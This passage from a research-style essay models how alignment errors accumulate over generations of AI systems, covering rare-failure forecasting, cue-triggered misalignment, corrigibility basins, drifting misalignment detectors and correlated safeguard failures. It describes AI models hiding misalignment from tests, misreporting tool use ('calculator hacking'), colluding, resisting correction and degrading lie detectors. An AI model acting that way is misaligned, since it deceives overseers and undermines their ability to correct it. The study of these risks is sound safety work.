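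Testers may also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. This is like estimating the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to an unrecorded species. The limit stays valid even if testers check it after every session and stop once it is low enough. The basic method assumes that the test tasks come from the same distribution as real use. An extension allows a different distribution, but testers have to know how the two differ.

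### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), people use language models so much that behaviour that never appeared in development is likely to become prominent after release. Several groups have tried to estimate the frequency of such behaviour without running millions of tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made use of the randomness in a model's answers. A query that gets a refusal in one test may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. They measured this probability for each query in a small test set, then used the ten highest values to predict the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. The forecast assumes that −ln p, where p is the probability for the worst query, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises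 tenfold. Suppose testers measure the first two rows of this table:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, but a smaller experiment with full answers also gave good forecasts.

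Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set contained, and they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same distribution. The method therefore predicts what happens when people ask more questions only if the kinds of questions stay the same.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure the probability of a harmful answer to a single query with fewer samples. They adjust the model's activations to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, sample from that version, and correct for the difference in probability between the two versions. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each such answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they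 could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

They also found that small changes in the input can greatly change a failure rate. They asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer at about 1 in a million. An AI model then reworded the question in 25 ways without trying to break the safeguards. For the most harmful version, the estimate was 19%, about 200,000 times as high. This makes the 10,000-fold increase in the example above seem less far-fetched, although that increase came from a change in how often a situation occurs. However, the 19% estimate is for only the worst rewording of a single question. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge, which can make mistakes.

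Other methods avoid building an unsafe version of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but devote more of the computation to partial answers that look likely to turn harmful. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, nine steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance make an event with a 1 in a billion chance.

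Parulekar and Liu tested events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only in very small models and only for the choice of a single word or word fragment. Some existing methods often found no examples and estimated the probability as zero, while another tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. An estimate of zero would be especially misleading in an accumulation model, because the total would stay zero over any number of generations.

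### Testing a successor on its predecessor's work

OpenAI has tried something close to a single step in a chain by taking past conversations with one model, removing the last answer, and having the next model write a new one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The fault in the example is only twice as common as this limit, so a fault a few times rarer would fall below it.

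*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how well simulated deployment predicted changes in the frequency of prohibited content. For types of content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Tests based on prompts that had caused trouble before were right 54% of the time. Across all 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would behave as badly as the old one.

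The simulation's worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

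So the change in conversations from one model to the next seems to have mattered fairly little. This is reassuring about successive chatbots with similar users. It is much weaker evidence about a chain in which one generation answers questions and a later one runs research projects, because the earlier generation's conversations would be a poor guide to the later one's work.

### Behaviour that depends on a cue

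The rare situation could be a particular task or a trivial detail of the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. Afterwards, the model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to food. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

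They found a larger effect with the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment. When this code made up 20% of the training data and the rest was ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions. When it was also told to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. If 1% of a developer's test prompts used this format, the average rate would be about 0.6%. A successor with the same behaviour that always worked in this format would misbehave about 36 times as often as that average.

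Safety training may not remove such behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained models first on insecure code, then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. A generation could therefore pass on a fault that its developers thought they had fixed. However, the experiments were small and artificial, and mixing in harmless data or training on it afterwards often reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present.

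Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that training data with little effect on its own can create a hidden conditional behaviour when researchers add clean data. This counts against any accumulation model that measures the error from each source separately and adds the results.

### An unchanged error in changing work

In accumulation models, a rise in a system's average loss usually means that its values have changed, but a change in how often each situation occurs can also raise the average on its own.

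Suppose the fault in the example passes unchanged through 24 generations. For the first 20, the rare situation makes up 0.001% of the work. Its share then grows tenfold with each generation, so the average loss reaches 10% at generation 24. A modeller who fits a rule to the first 20 generations will forecast no growth, while one who uses only the last few will conclude that misalignment increases tenfold with every generation. Both will be wrong about the system's values, which never changed. If developers gave generation 24 the same work as generation 1, its average loss would fall back to 0.001% even though the fault remained.

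## Working out how errors combine from one generation to the next

Suppose a modeller has a sound way to measure the distance between sets of values, uses the same environment for every generation, and knows how far each generation moved. The total distance is then at most the sum of the steps, which follows from the triangle inequality without further assumptions. For fifty steps of 0.01, the total is at most 0.50.

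The total could also be zero, since every second step might undo the one before it. It has a lower limit above zero only if one step is longer than all the others put together. So the step sizes alone only tell us that the total is between 0 and 0.50. A more precise forecast requires knowing which way the steps point and whether later generations correct the errors they inherit.

### Consistent and random errors

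The straight-line and random-direction models each assume errors of one kind, but a real step probably contains some of both. If developers train every generation toward the same slightly wrong target, part of the error will repeat. Other parts will depend on accidents, such as the order of the training data. Let b be the length of the part that repeats and r the typical length of the random part. After n generations, the average squared distance is

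(nb)² + nr².

The consistent part grows in proportion to n and the random part only in proportion to √n, so even a small consistent part eventually exceeds the random part. If each step is 0.01 long and its consistent part is 0.002, its random part is 0.0098, because the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the step's length.

| Generations | Consistent part, nb | Random part, r√n | Total | Random share of the squared distance |
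| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 71% |
| 24 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.068 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.098 | 0.223 | 19% |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.219 | 1.024 | 5% |

After 500 generations, the total error is more than four times the 0.22 that someone would forecast by assuming that the errors mostly cancel. Someone who examined a single step might make that assumption, because they would find almost pure noise.

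### Measuring the two kinds in one model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistent and random error in current models. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error incoherence".

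For coding tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. Suppose a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and an agent passes one test in 80% of its attempts. Its average score is 0.8, which is 0.2 below a pass, so the squared bias is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The two add up to the failure rate of 20%, and the error incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%. If the agent never passes the test, all of the error is bias.

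The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, coding and safety questions. Failures became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty explains some of this, because models reason for longer about harder questions. But Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, and errors were more random in the longer ones, even though accuracy was about the same. The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less random. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed level or rose with model size, but that trend was noisy.

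To test a remedy, they also collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, but the bias didn't change.

Training a successor on thousands of a model's own answers has an effect similar to averaging them. The model's random mistakes should largely cancel out, while its consistent ones pass to the successor at full strength. Averaging doesn't help with a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a safety test. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually accumulates over a series of actions unless something actively corrects it.

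Their study covers single models, not chains, and an error that is consistent within one model can be random across a chain. Suppose developers train generation 3 ten times from different random starting points, and each of the ten models has its own quirk that appears in answer after answer. This method would count each quirk as bias. But if the ten quirks have nothing in common, they would be random error in a chain, and quirks from successive generations would partly cancel. To estimate b and r for a chain, researchers would have to train whole generations repeatedly, which takes far more computation than asking one model the same question 30 times.

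Critics doubted how much the results imply about alignment. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error incoherence close to 1, which is no evidence that it won't pursue harmful goals. RobertM also complains that the paper more or less assumes away deceptive scheming. This is a problem for the coding measure, because if a model deliberately sabotaged a task in 1% of its attempts, 99% of that error would count as variance. In the comments on the critique, someone writing as one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstates the implications for alignment.

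Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training targets for their tasks were close to what people intended. They worry that when a target is wrong, that mistake will account for most of the error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. If developers reuse a wrong target, every generation repeats the same mistake, which makes b larger.

### Adding correction

None of these calculations allows a generation to repair what it inherited. The simplest formula that does is

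e′ = ae + b.

Here e is the error a generation inherits, a is the factor by which that error shrinks or grows, b is the new error the generation adds, and e′ is the error it passes on.

If a is below 1, the error settles at the level where each generation removes as much as it adds. Setting e′ equal to e gives this level as b/(1 − a). With a = 0.8 and b = 0.02, it is 0.02/0.2, or 0.10. A generation that inherits an error of 0.10 removes a fifth of it, or 0.02, and adds 0.02 of its own. The error approaches 0.10 whether the chain starts with an error of 0 or 0.50.

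If a is exactly 1, the error grows in a straight line. If a is above 1, each generation magnifies what it inherits, and the error grows without limit. The self-distillation experiment, in which a slight push toward compliance seemed to grow with each round, looks more like this case, at least until compliance neared 100%. These are the errors for chains that start at zero, with b = 0.02:

| Generations | a = 0.8 | a = 0.98 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
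| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 23.28 |
| Eventually | 0.10 | 1.00 | No limit | No limit |

After three generations the four chains are almost indistinguishable, so a short record gives a poor estimate of a. The final level is very sensitive to a when a is close to 1. Raising a from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the level to 0.20, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.98 multiplies the level by ten.

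Correction helps even more with random errors. If each new error has length r and a random direction, the typical distance settles at r/√(1 − a²). With r = 0.02 and a = 0.8, the distance is 0.033, a third of the distance for consistent errors of the same size.

### One uncorrected direction out of 100

The formula applies a single factor, a, to the whole error. But an error in many dimensions may shrink in some and grow in others. The following numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured such factors in a real chain.

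Suppose values have 100 dimensions, and the first system is off by 0.01 in each. Its total distance from people's values is 0.01 × √100, or 0.10. Each generation multiplies the error by 0.8 in 99 of the dimensions and by 1.1 in the remaining one, and adds no new error.

| Generation | 99 shrinking dimensions together | The growing dimension | Total distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
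| 5 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 1.174 | 1.174 |

The total falls in each of the first nine generations, so developers who tracked only this number would have good reason to be pleased. Fitting a constant rate of decline to those generations would give a forecast of about 0.00007 for generation 50, but the actual total is 1.17, more than 10,000 times as large.

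The largest factor determines how the error changes in the long run, so an average factor of 0.803 across the 100 dimensions does not mean that the chain corrects itself. An argument that it does has to cover every direction in which an error could arise, because the total error can shrink for many generations while the error in one direction grows.

### The case for a basin of attraction

A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process moves toward the same end point. In the correction formula, a value of *a* below 1 gives such a basin. Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that AI systems can have one if they are corrigible, which roughly means that they are willing to let people correct them and will help people do so.

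Christiano argues that most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so if an agent has a distorted version of people's preferences, the distortion persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano compares the chain of successors to a person walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

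If this is right, a modeller could mostly ignore small errors and concentrate on events large enough to push a system out of the basin. Christiano similarly writes that the basin means researchers can "consider failures as discrete events".

The ravine requires a particular kind of corrigibility. Christiano has in mind an agent that acts on the overseer's preferences about each action as it comes up. It switches off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to at that moment. Christiano thinks this preference is easy to predict without a detailed model of the person, and that more capable agents will predict it better. By contrast, if an agent accepts correction only because it thinks doing so serves long-term goals it shares with the overseer, it has a reason to resist once its goals differ slightly from the overseer's.

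Christiano also admits that some small changes to a mind would certainly throw it off the path. On this view, the task is to design agents that recover from the changes likely to happen. He grants that corrigibility learned in training could fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility doesn't by itself protect against such failures.

### Correction toward whose values?

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, questions where the basin leads. A corrigible system moves toward its overseer's preferences, but the overseer may be wrong about what is good. People may put too much weight on a current ideology, or surround themselves with advisers who agree with them. They may also make innocent mistakes about new experiences that powerful AI makes possible. (All this assumes that people can be wrong about their own values.)

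Suppose correction holds a chain within 0.10 of the overseer's present values, but those values are 0.30 away from the ones the overseer ought to have. By the triangle inequality, the chain then stays between 0.20 and 0.40 away from the right values, and better correction toward the overseer can't bring it closer than 0.20.

Dai concludes that a corrigible AI is safe only if the combination of people and AI also has a broad basin around people's true values. But such a basin would also help developers who tried to give an AI the right values directly, which removes much of the reason for preferring corrigibility.

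One reply was that a basin probably exists if people are careful enough, but it may be very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. On this view, an AI that tries to work out values roughly as people do could look for mistakes in its own reasoning and, if it starts close enough to the right principles, remove them faster than it makes new ones. This means that a is below 1, but only for certain starting points. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, estimating generously that the equivalent of three people were working full-time on the relevant philosophical questions in relation to AI risk.

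Another commenter defended corrigibility on different grounds, arguing that people can live with mistaken values for a while and that the real danger is making them permanent, which corrigibility is meant to prevent. Dai was unconvinced, because overseers with little interest in arguments against their own beliefs might themselves make those beliefs permanent.

Another question in the discussion was whether the process has more than one end point. People influence the AI, the AI influences the society in which the next people grow up, and each step might look reasonable to everyone alive at the time. The process could then settle in any of several places, including some that would horrify people today, so an error that settles doesn't necessarily lead to a good outcome.

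### Whether many dimensions make a basin unlikely

The thin dimensions are the main worry in the 100-dimension illustration, and AI researchers have argued online about how likely they are. Sceptics point out that a stable basin requires something to pull the system back along every dimension. If there are a million dimensions, a million separate claims must all be true, and each one makes a stable basin less probable.

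Defenders answer that a conjunction of many claims isn't always improbable. If 1 + 1 equals 2, then it doesn't equal 3, 4 or any other number, and a single proof covers all of these claims. Similarly, if a corrigible AI notices drift and wants to fix it, that one fact may explain why it would correct drift along any dimension. One defender joked that the sceptics' reasoning would also rule out valleys, since a valley's lowest point has to be lower than the ground to the north, the north-east, the north-north-east and so on. Valleys exist because the same geological processes shape the ground in all directions.

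The disagreement is largely about whether the dimensions are independent. Suppose each dimension has a 99% chance of being self-correcting. If the chances are independent, the probability that all the dimensions are self-correcting is 37% for 100 dimensions and 0.004% for 1,000. If one common cause determines whether all of them are self-correcting, the probability is 99% for any number of dimensions.

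The sceptics accept that a common cause would be enough to correct drift in every dimension, but doubt that developers have one. Training that always increased an accurate measure of corrigibility would work, but nobody has such a measure. The AI would have to monitor itself instead, and learning could change its understanding of corrigibility, its desire to be corrigible and its ability to notice drift. Defenders reply that the changes likely in practice affect relatively few of the possible dimensions.

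The exchange also separated the claim that a fully corrigible AI stays corrigible from the claim that a partly corrigible AI will help people make it fully corrigible. The second claim seems harder to defend. For example, an AI might always do what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. It would behave perfectly in more than 99.9% of situations, but it would have a reason to resist when people tried to remove the exception. It is very close to corrigible when measured by how often it obeys, but it may be outside the basin.

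### When tests stop finding faults

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that correction will work well at first and then stop working. Developers find a fault, work out its cause and fix it. This quickly removes the faults that tests can reveal but leaves the others.

Gillen compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake for testing. Leaks and poor handling are easy to find and fix on a lake. Most of the difficulty is in making the ship survive an ocean storm after ten years of rust and wear, which requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The AI equivalent of the worn ship in the storm is a system that has run many large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. Gillen thinks researchers lack a good theory of how that system will differ from the one they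 tested.

Machine learning adds a difficulty that shipbuilders don't have. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, but this may only teach the system to pass the tests, leaving developers without evidence that anything is wrong. The AI's help is also limited because, like people, it can only guess at the effects of a change beforehand.

In the 100-dimension example, the tests would cover the 99 dimensions where the error shrinks and miss the one where it grows. Adding more tests of the same kind would make the error shrink faster in those 99 without affecting the other one.

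The discussion under the essay produced several objections:

- **The AI could report problems as they begin.** It needn't predict them long in advance or wait until they have taken over. Gillen agreed that this middle ground exists but expected most changes to be abrupt, since a person who stops endorsing a habit usually does so at once. The objector replied that people often take years to change a habit, and that religious believers tend to lose their faith in stages.
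- **Developers could extend the tests gradually.** They could take the ship to sea for half an hour on a calm day, return and study the measurements. Gillen's answer to a similar proposal is that an AI above human level may recognise tests and pass them.
- **The lake may be enough like the ocean.** A ship built to twice the strength it needs on the lake might survive. The commenter who raised this possibility didn't believe it but thought that some optimists might.
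- **More capable systems can do more of the work.** An AI that is close to aligned, and knows that it doesn't fully understand what people want, could study the question itself. Gillen replied that such an AI would correct only some kinds of mistake, and that the important mistakes are those it would have no wish to correct.

Gillen's argument is a good reason not to treat a falling number of visible faults as evidence about invisible ones. The conclusion that this path is "near guaranteed to fail" has much weaker support. Gillen reached it by imagining faults that would pass every test and then making what he calls a gut-level estimate. He acknowledges that deliberately searching for possible faults can lead someone to overestimate the risk.

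### Models of alignment drift

Like Gillen's argument, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis implies that fixed tests eventually stop working. Clymer and colleagues compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room. Both are in an unusual state, and random changes tend to move them toward more ordinary states unless something counteracts those changes, as a steady supply of heat does for the pot.

Clymer and colleagues also raise an objection to the comparison. Developers would remove a system that was visibly misaligned, so drift has to lead to hidden misalignment, which is also an unusual state. The hypothesis therefore depends on three further claims. There must be far more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. There must be a path from alignment to hidden misalignment that involves no loss of performance. And long training must tend to end in hidden misalignment. They know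 of no tests of these claims.

In their population model, every agent starts out aligned. Each has its own probability of becoming misaligned in a given step, and tests can detect misalignment in some agents but not in others. After each step, developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with new aligned agents, whose characteristics are drawn from those still in the population.

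The aligned share fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the loss between steps 10 and 100 was about the same as the loss between steps 100 and 1,000. This happens because the agents that drift quickly are removed first. After 10 steps, most of the remaining agents take more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps, most take more than 20. None of the cases of e′ = ae + b behaves like this. The loss keeps slowing, but the aligned share doesn't settle at a level that correction can hold.

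Alignment can fall a lot in early generations even if it declines slowly later. When Clymer and colleagues started with fewer of the agents that drift very slowly, undetectable misalignment had more time to build up before the decline levelled off. They conclude that drift could be too slow to matter or very fast.

The four parameters of the other toy model are capability, alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a misalignment detector. Apart from the occasional nudge toward misalignment, training rewards capability and a high alignment reading from the detector. If the system is 80% aligned and the detector's bias is 10 points, the reading is 90%.

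The bias grows over time for two reasons. First, a noisy detector sometimes gives false alarms, and training to avoid the resulting penalty can make alarms rarer. Second, correcting the system after a genuine alarm improves its alignment but also makes the detector slightly less sensitive. Clymer and colleagues compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery floor, where each blow drives the nail deeper but also pushes the box away. Eventually the reading can stay at 100% while the system becomes badly misaligned.

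This means that a may not be constant along a chain. Suppose a starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.01 with each generation as the detector becomes less reliable, while b stays at 0.02. The error is 0.11 after 10 generations, 0.24 after 20 and 0.63 after 30. If a had stayed at 0.8, the error would never have passed 0.10.

The decline isn't inevitable, even in the toy model. A change that makes a detector less sensitive might also damage an ability the system needs, such as writing code. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for detector bias, alignment no longer fell to zero, and with a high enough penalty the system stayed aligned.

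Clymer and colleagues found mixed evidence about real models. Earlier studies showed that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning seemed mostly benign, even though it had no training for harmlessness or honesty. Most of the misalignment the researchers had seen looked like characters from the training data or behaviour that training had rewarded, not like goals that models had reached by chance.

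Their own experiment tested only the first half of the hypothesis, that systems drift when nothing selects for alignment. They fine-tuned two models on ordinary instruction-following data, then gave them scenarios in which a model could break the law or mislead people to protect itself. Llama 3 70B hardly changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit steady drift, and they couldn't explain why the two models differed. They also fine-tuned each model only once, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over several generations.

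Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents but are less sure about more powerful ones, which may hide misalignment better and change more often. But developers may unintentionally select for stability, and AI labour could improve the detectors. They add that many people keep roughly the same values for a decade or more.

One commenter objected that training a system to complete tasks, regardless of how, shouldn't count as drift. If such a system becomes misaligned, training has given it the wrong goal. In the terms used above, that error belongs in b, because it repeats whenever developers train a new generation the same way.

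Measuring an AI's error only before release can also miss part of it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with largely benign motives at release could develop widespread dangerous ones while in use, and that this is the most plausible way for consistent, adversarial misalignment to arise in the near future. If a system trains its successor after months of work, the successor may inherit the error the system has by then. A modeller who uses the error measured before release would then start the next generation from too low a number.

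## Replacing the single number

A modeller who can't justify a single number can still draw useful conclusions about a chain. They can count failures instead of measuring distance, keep several measurements with a separate limit on each, or model misalignment and oversight as quantities that affect each other. All three approaches depend on knowing which errors tend to occur together.

### Counting failures

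A modeller who wants to count failures needs a definition under which each generation either fails or doesn't. Suppose a generation fails if it introduces a fault that could cause a catastrophe, and each generation has a 0.1% chance of doing so. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure in 50 generations is then at most 50 × 0.1%, or 5%.

To see why, imagine 10,000 chains of 50 generations. Each generation fails in 10 of the chains, which makes 500 failures in all, and 500 failures can affect at most 500 chains. If some chains have more than one failure, fewer than 500 are affected. The limit therefore holds however the failures are related:

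| How failures are related | Chance of at least one in 50 generations |
| --- | --- |
| No chain has more than one | 5% |
| Independent | 4.9% |
| All occur in the same chains | 0.1% |

The last row could describe failures with a single cause, such as a flaw in a test that developers use for every generation.

A rate of 0.02% per generation keeps the total under 1% over 50 generations. The rates needn't be equal. A modeller could allow 0.5% for one generation with radically new abilities and about 0.01% for each of the other 49.

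This method doesn't require measuring the distance between values or, unlike the (1 − p)^n model, assuming a constant rate. It suits a chain in which small errors correct themselves, as Christiano expects of corrigible systems. But it can miss a catastrophe that builds up from faults too small to count as failures, or from an inherited error that grows in one dimension. It also doesn't account for repairs. If later generations removed nine out of ten faults before they did any harm, 5% would greatly overstate the risk.

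### Where the rates come from

The rates are hard to estimate. By the 3/N rule, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.02% requires 15,000 trials without a failure. Each trial here means building a whole generation, and no developer will build 15,000 generations to estimate the rate for the next one.

Developers also cannot put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they have to rely on the proxies that Bowkis and colleagues describe. A rate of 0.02% would therefore be a conclusion from a large body of evidence, and it could be badly wrong even if every piece of evidence were sound.

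Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads them, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or a chance of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is, the chance of scheming is

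95% × 0.1% + 5% × 50% = 2.6%.

That is 26 times as high. If developers relied on this theory for all 50 generations, adding up the 2.6% would give 130%, which is useless as an upper limit. It would be better to count a wrong theory as a single failure with a 5% chance, then add 50 × 0.1% for everything else. The total is at most 10%, twice the 5% that someone who overlooked the shared theory would report.

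This only works for shared causes that the modeller has noticed. Copies of an AI share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods and concepts. Papers can also be related as a group even if no two of them are. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and notes whether they match, knowing one of the three results doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing two determines the third. The relationships can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

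Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a tool from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Developers could also rely on fewer pieces of evidence, but if an agent chooses the most important papers, people have to trust its choice. Another proposal is for an agent to write a few new studies that condense a large body of research. Developers would score the new studies by how well a second agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research.

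The assessment of Agent N+1 must also cover whether people will be able to check its research well enough to judge Agent N+2. So a generation whose safety research nobody can check should probably count as a failure, even if its values are fine.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers could try to reach a very low failure rate by combining several imperfect safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing, where a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. The chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 billion if the safeguards fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

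Correlation has the opposite effect across generations. One failed generation is enough to cause a catastrophe, so for given failure rates, the chance of at least one failure is lower when failures tend to occur together. A modeller who assumes independence everywhere could therefore be far too optimistic about each generation's failure rate and slightly too pessimistic about how those rates combine.

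For example, four independent safeguards, each with a 10% failure rate, would all fail together 0.01% of the time per generation, below the 0.02% target. But if each generation has a 1% chance of a condition that defeats them all, adding similar safeguards can't get the rate below 1%. At that rate, the union bound on the chance of at least one failure over 50 generations would be 50%.

Dung and Mai looked for such conditions by comparing seven alignment techniques:

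- RLHF
- RLAIF, in which an AI gives the feedback by following written rules
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge
- representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals
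- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one

They asked which of seven conditions might defeat each technique. This table leaves out three combinations that they marked as unclear:

| Condition | Techniques it might defeat |
| --- | --- |
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
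| Capability is extreme or jumps suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Deception emerges early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AIs collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
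| Alignment training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are cheap and easy to combine, but they share five of the seven conditions, so using all three may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only the last one, although nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general system. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons. If the existing safeguards fail 10% of the time, adding an independent one that fails 30% of the time reduces the overall failure rate to 3%, while adding one that always fails when they do leaves it at 10%.

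The comparison is a useful checklist, but it can't be used to work out correlations for a model. Two techniques may share a weakness and still rarely fail together, and Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely any of the conditions is. They call the analysis exploratory, and some of the entries are doubtful. For example, in their table iterated amplification has no problem with deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

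### Five objectives in strict order

Counting failures puts lying and disobeying a shutdown order in the same category. A modeller who keeps separate measurements can set a limit on each, so that good results on one can't hide bad results on another. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies this idea to the design of the agent itself. The agent has five objectives, in order of importance:

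1. **Deference.** It scores +1 for waiting for human approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if everything it tells people is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses up to 1 point for side effects, measured by how much an action changes what is achievable on a range of other goals.
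5. **Usefulness.** It scores between −B and B for the task itself.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights are far enough apart that gains on less important objectives can't make up for breaking a more important rule. Suppose B is 1 and the weights are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Acting without approval changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 16 points. The agent could gain at most 13 points by doing so (8 for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for usefulness), so waiting scores at least 3 points higher. By the same reasoning, telling the truth scores at least 3 points higher than lying. Avoiding side effects scores at least 1 point higher than causing them, if even the smallest side effect incurs the full one-point penalty.

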